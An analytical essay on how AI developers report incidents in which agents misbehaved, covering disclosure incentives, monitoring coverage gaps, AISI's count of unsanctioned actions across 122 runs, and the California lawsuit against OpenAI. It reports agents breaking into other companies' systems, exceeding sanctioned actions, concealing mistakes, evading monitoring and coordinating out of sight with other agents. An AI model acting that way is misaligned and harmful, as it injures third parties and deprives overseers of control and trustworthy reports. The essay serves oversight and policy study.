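Unlike a drug company reporting a patient's death, an AI developer can gain from reporting that its model broke into another company, because the report also shows customers and investors how capable the model is. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what "highly capable AI agents" can now do, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

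California Attorney General Bonta is sceptical of this framing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to OpenAI's "self-serving statements", which it says evoke science fiction about rogue AI, and argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) likewise says that whether the models are "powerful" matters less than whether anyone can control them. Both object to the emphasis on power, which is a milder criticism than saying OpenAI disclosed the attack to impress customers.

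Pusateri gives the favourable reading, that OpenAI is trying to understand the problem and help the whole industry. He has a financial interest in saying so, but AISI, which has no model to sell, described its own incident in similarly strong terms. It called the agents' behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" and said it was disclosing the incident so that others could learn from it. A frank description of a dangerous model makes it sound capable, whatever the motive.

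The wish to look capable has probably affected how developers describe incidents more than when they report them. If developers disclosed incidents mainly to advertise, they would publish the impressive ones and hide the unimpressive ones. Consistent with that, Google confirmed that its model had got into systems by guessing login details only after a press report. But OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, which Kwon described as "not super-sophisticated", and did so in a private email, which would not have worked as advertising. The publicity has also led to a lawsuit.

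### The incidents nobody has counted

Some AI incidents go unrecorded because monitoring misses them. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it disclosed. At that coverage, even a monitor that flags every problem in the samples it checks has an 80% chance of missing something that happens once. If the same behaviour appears in ten separate samples, the chance of missing all ten falls to about 11%. Partial monitoring will therefore probably catch a common behaviour but miss a single break-in. Even common behaviour can take time to find, as with the instructions to conceal mistakes, which the monitor caught after six weeks.

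Searches of old records miss cases too. Anthropic's first scan missed one of its four incidents. Hugging Face, which had been attacked, at first found only a quarter of the secrets that a second method later recovered from the attackers' records. Transluce moved the date of the earliest known activity by agents of this kind from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

AI companies decide what to publish. Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents from the public record, but warn that they can't estimate how common such behaviour is, because the record includes only cases that were both noticed and disclosed.

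Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year. Monitoring covers 20 of them, staff recognise 15 and the company discloses 10. The next year another 100 happen, but the company doubles its monitoring and so discloses 20. Newspapers could report that incidents had doubled, even though the number of incidents stayed the same.

### Ten runs in 122

AISI's report is more informative because it counts the tests in which nothing went wrong. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models. The table shows the rate for each model, calculated from the report's figures.

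| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

If a company had disclosed the same 19 actions without the number of runs, readers could not have known whether they came from 20 tests or 20 million. With the number, they can see that Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than the other models in this test. They can also see that a model with no incidents in 44 runs could still have a true incident rate of nearly 7%.

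The 8% comes from tests under conditions that differed from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safety filters, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. The rate also depends heavily on the test. When Anthropic recreated its own incidents, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs, and newer models did so in about 30%.

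AISI also had less to lose than a company because it had no customers or share price to protect. It still had to admit that its monitoring had not kept up with the models, which is embarrassing for an institute whose job is testing them. Developers could publish similar counts from their own tests, though outsiders would have to trust them to include every run.

### Risks that everyone wants known

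Before any of these incidents, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state's governor on when reporting systems work. It noted that compliance can be low even when reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. It argued that reporting may work better for "common interest risks", which the people who must report also want known, or when the law adds an incentive such as a safe harbour (protection from penalties). It added that organisations can report an event accurately only if they are equipped to notice it, and the gaps in monitoring support this point.

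Many aviation risks are of this kind. United's pilots lost nothing if TWA's learned about a confusing clearance, and both airlines wanted to avoid crashing into the hill. Only some AI incidents are similar.

| What the developer could report | Does it share an interest in reporting? |
|---|---|
| An outsider stole model weights | Mostly, because the developer is the victim, though the theft may alarm investors |
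| An agent found an unknown flaw in widely used software | Yes, because every user of the software needs the repair |
| An agent found a way to evade monitoring | Partly, because all developers need to know, but a full account may reveal training methods to competitors |
| An agent broke into someone else's system | Weakly, because the owner needs to know but may sue |
| Managers ignored an earlier warning | No, because the report is mainly evidence against the company |

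Even an incident in the first group can stay private. OpenAI didn't tell the FBI when a hacker copied details of its technology in 2023, even though the company was the victim.

Most real incidents belong in several rows. The Hugging Face attack revealed a software flaw, agents that coordinated out of sight, and a late-May warning that got no adequate response. Developers have a good reason to share the first two, and OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. Developers have much less reason to volunteer when their staff first noticed a problem, and those dates are missing for most of the 2026 incidents. A safe harbour might persuade companies to report more of what their models did, but an overseer will probably have to require them to disclose when their staff first knew.
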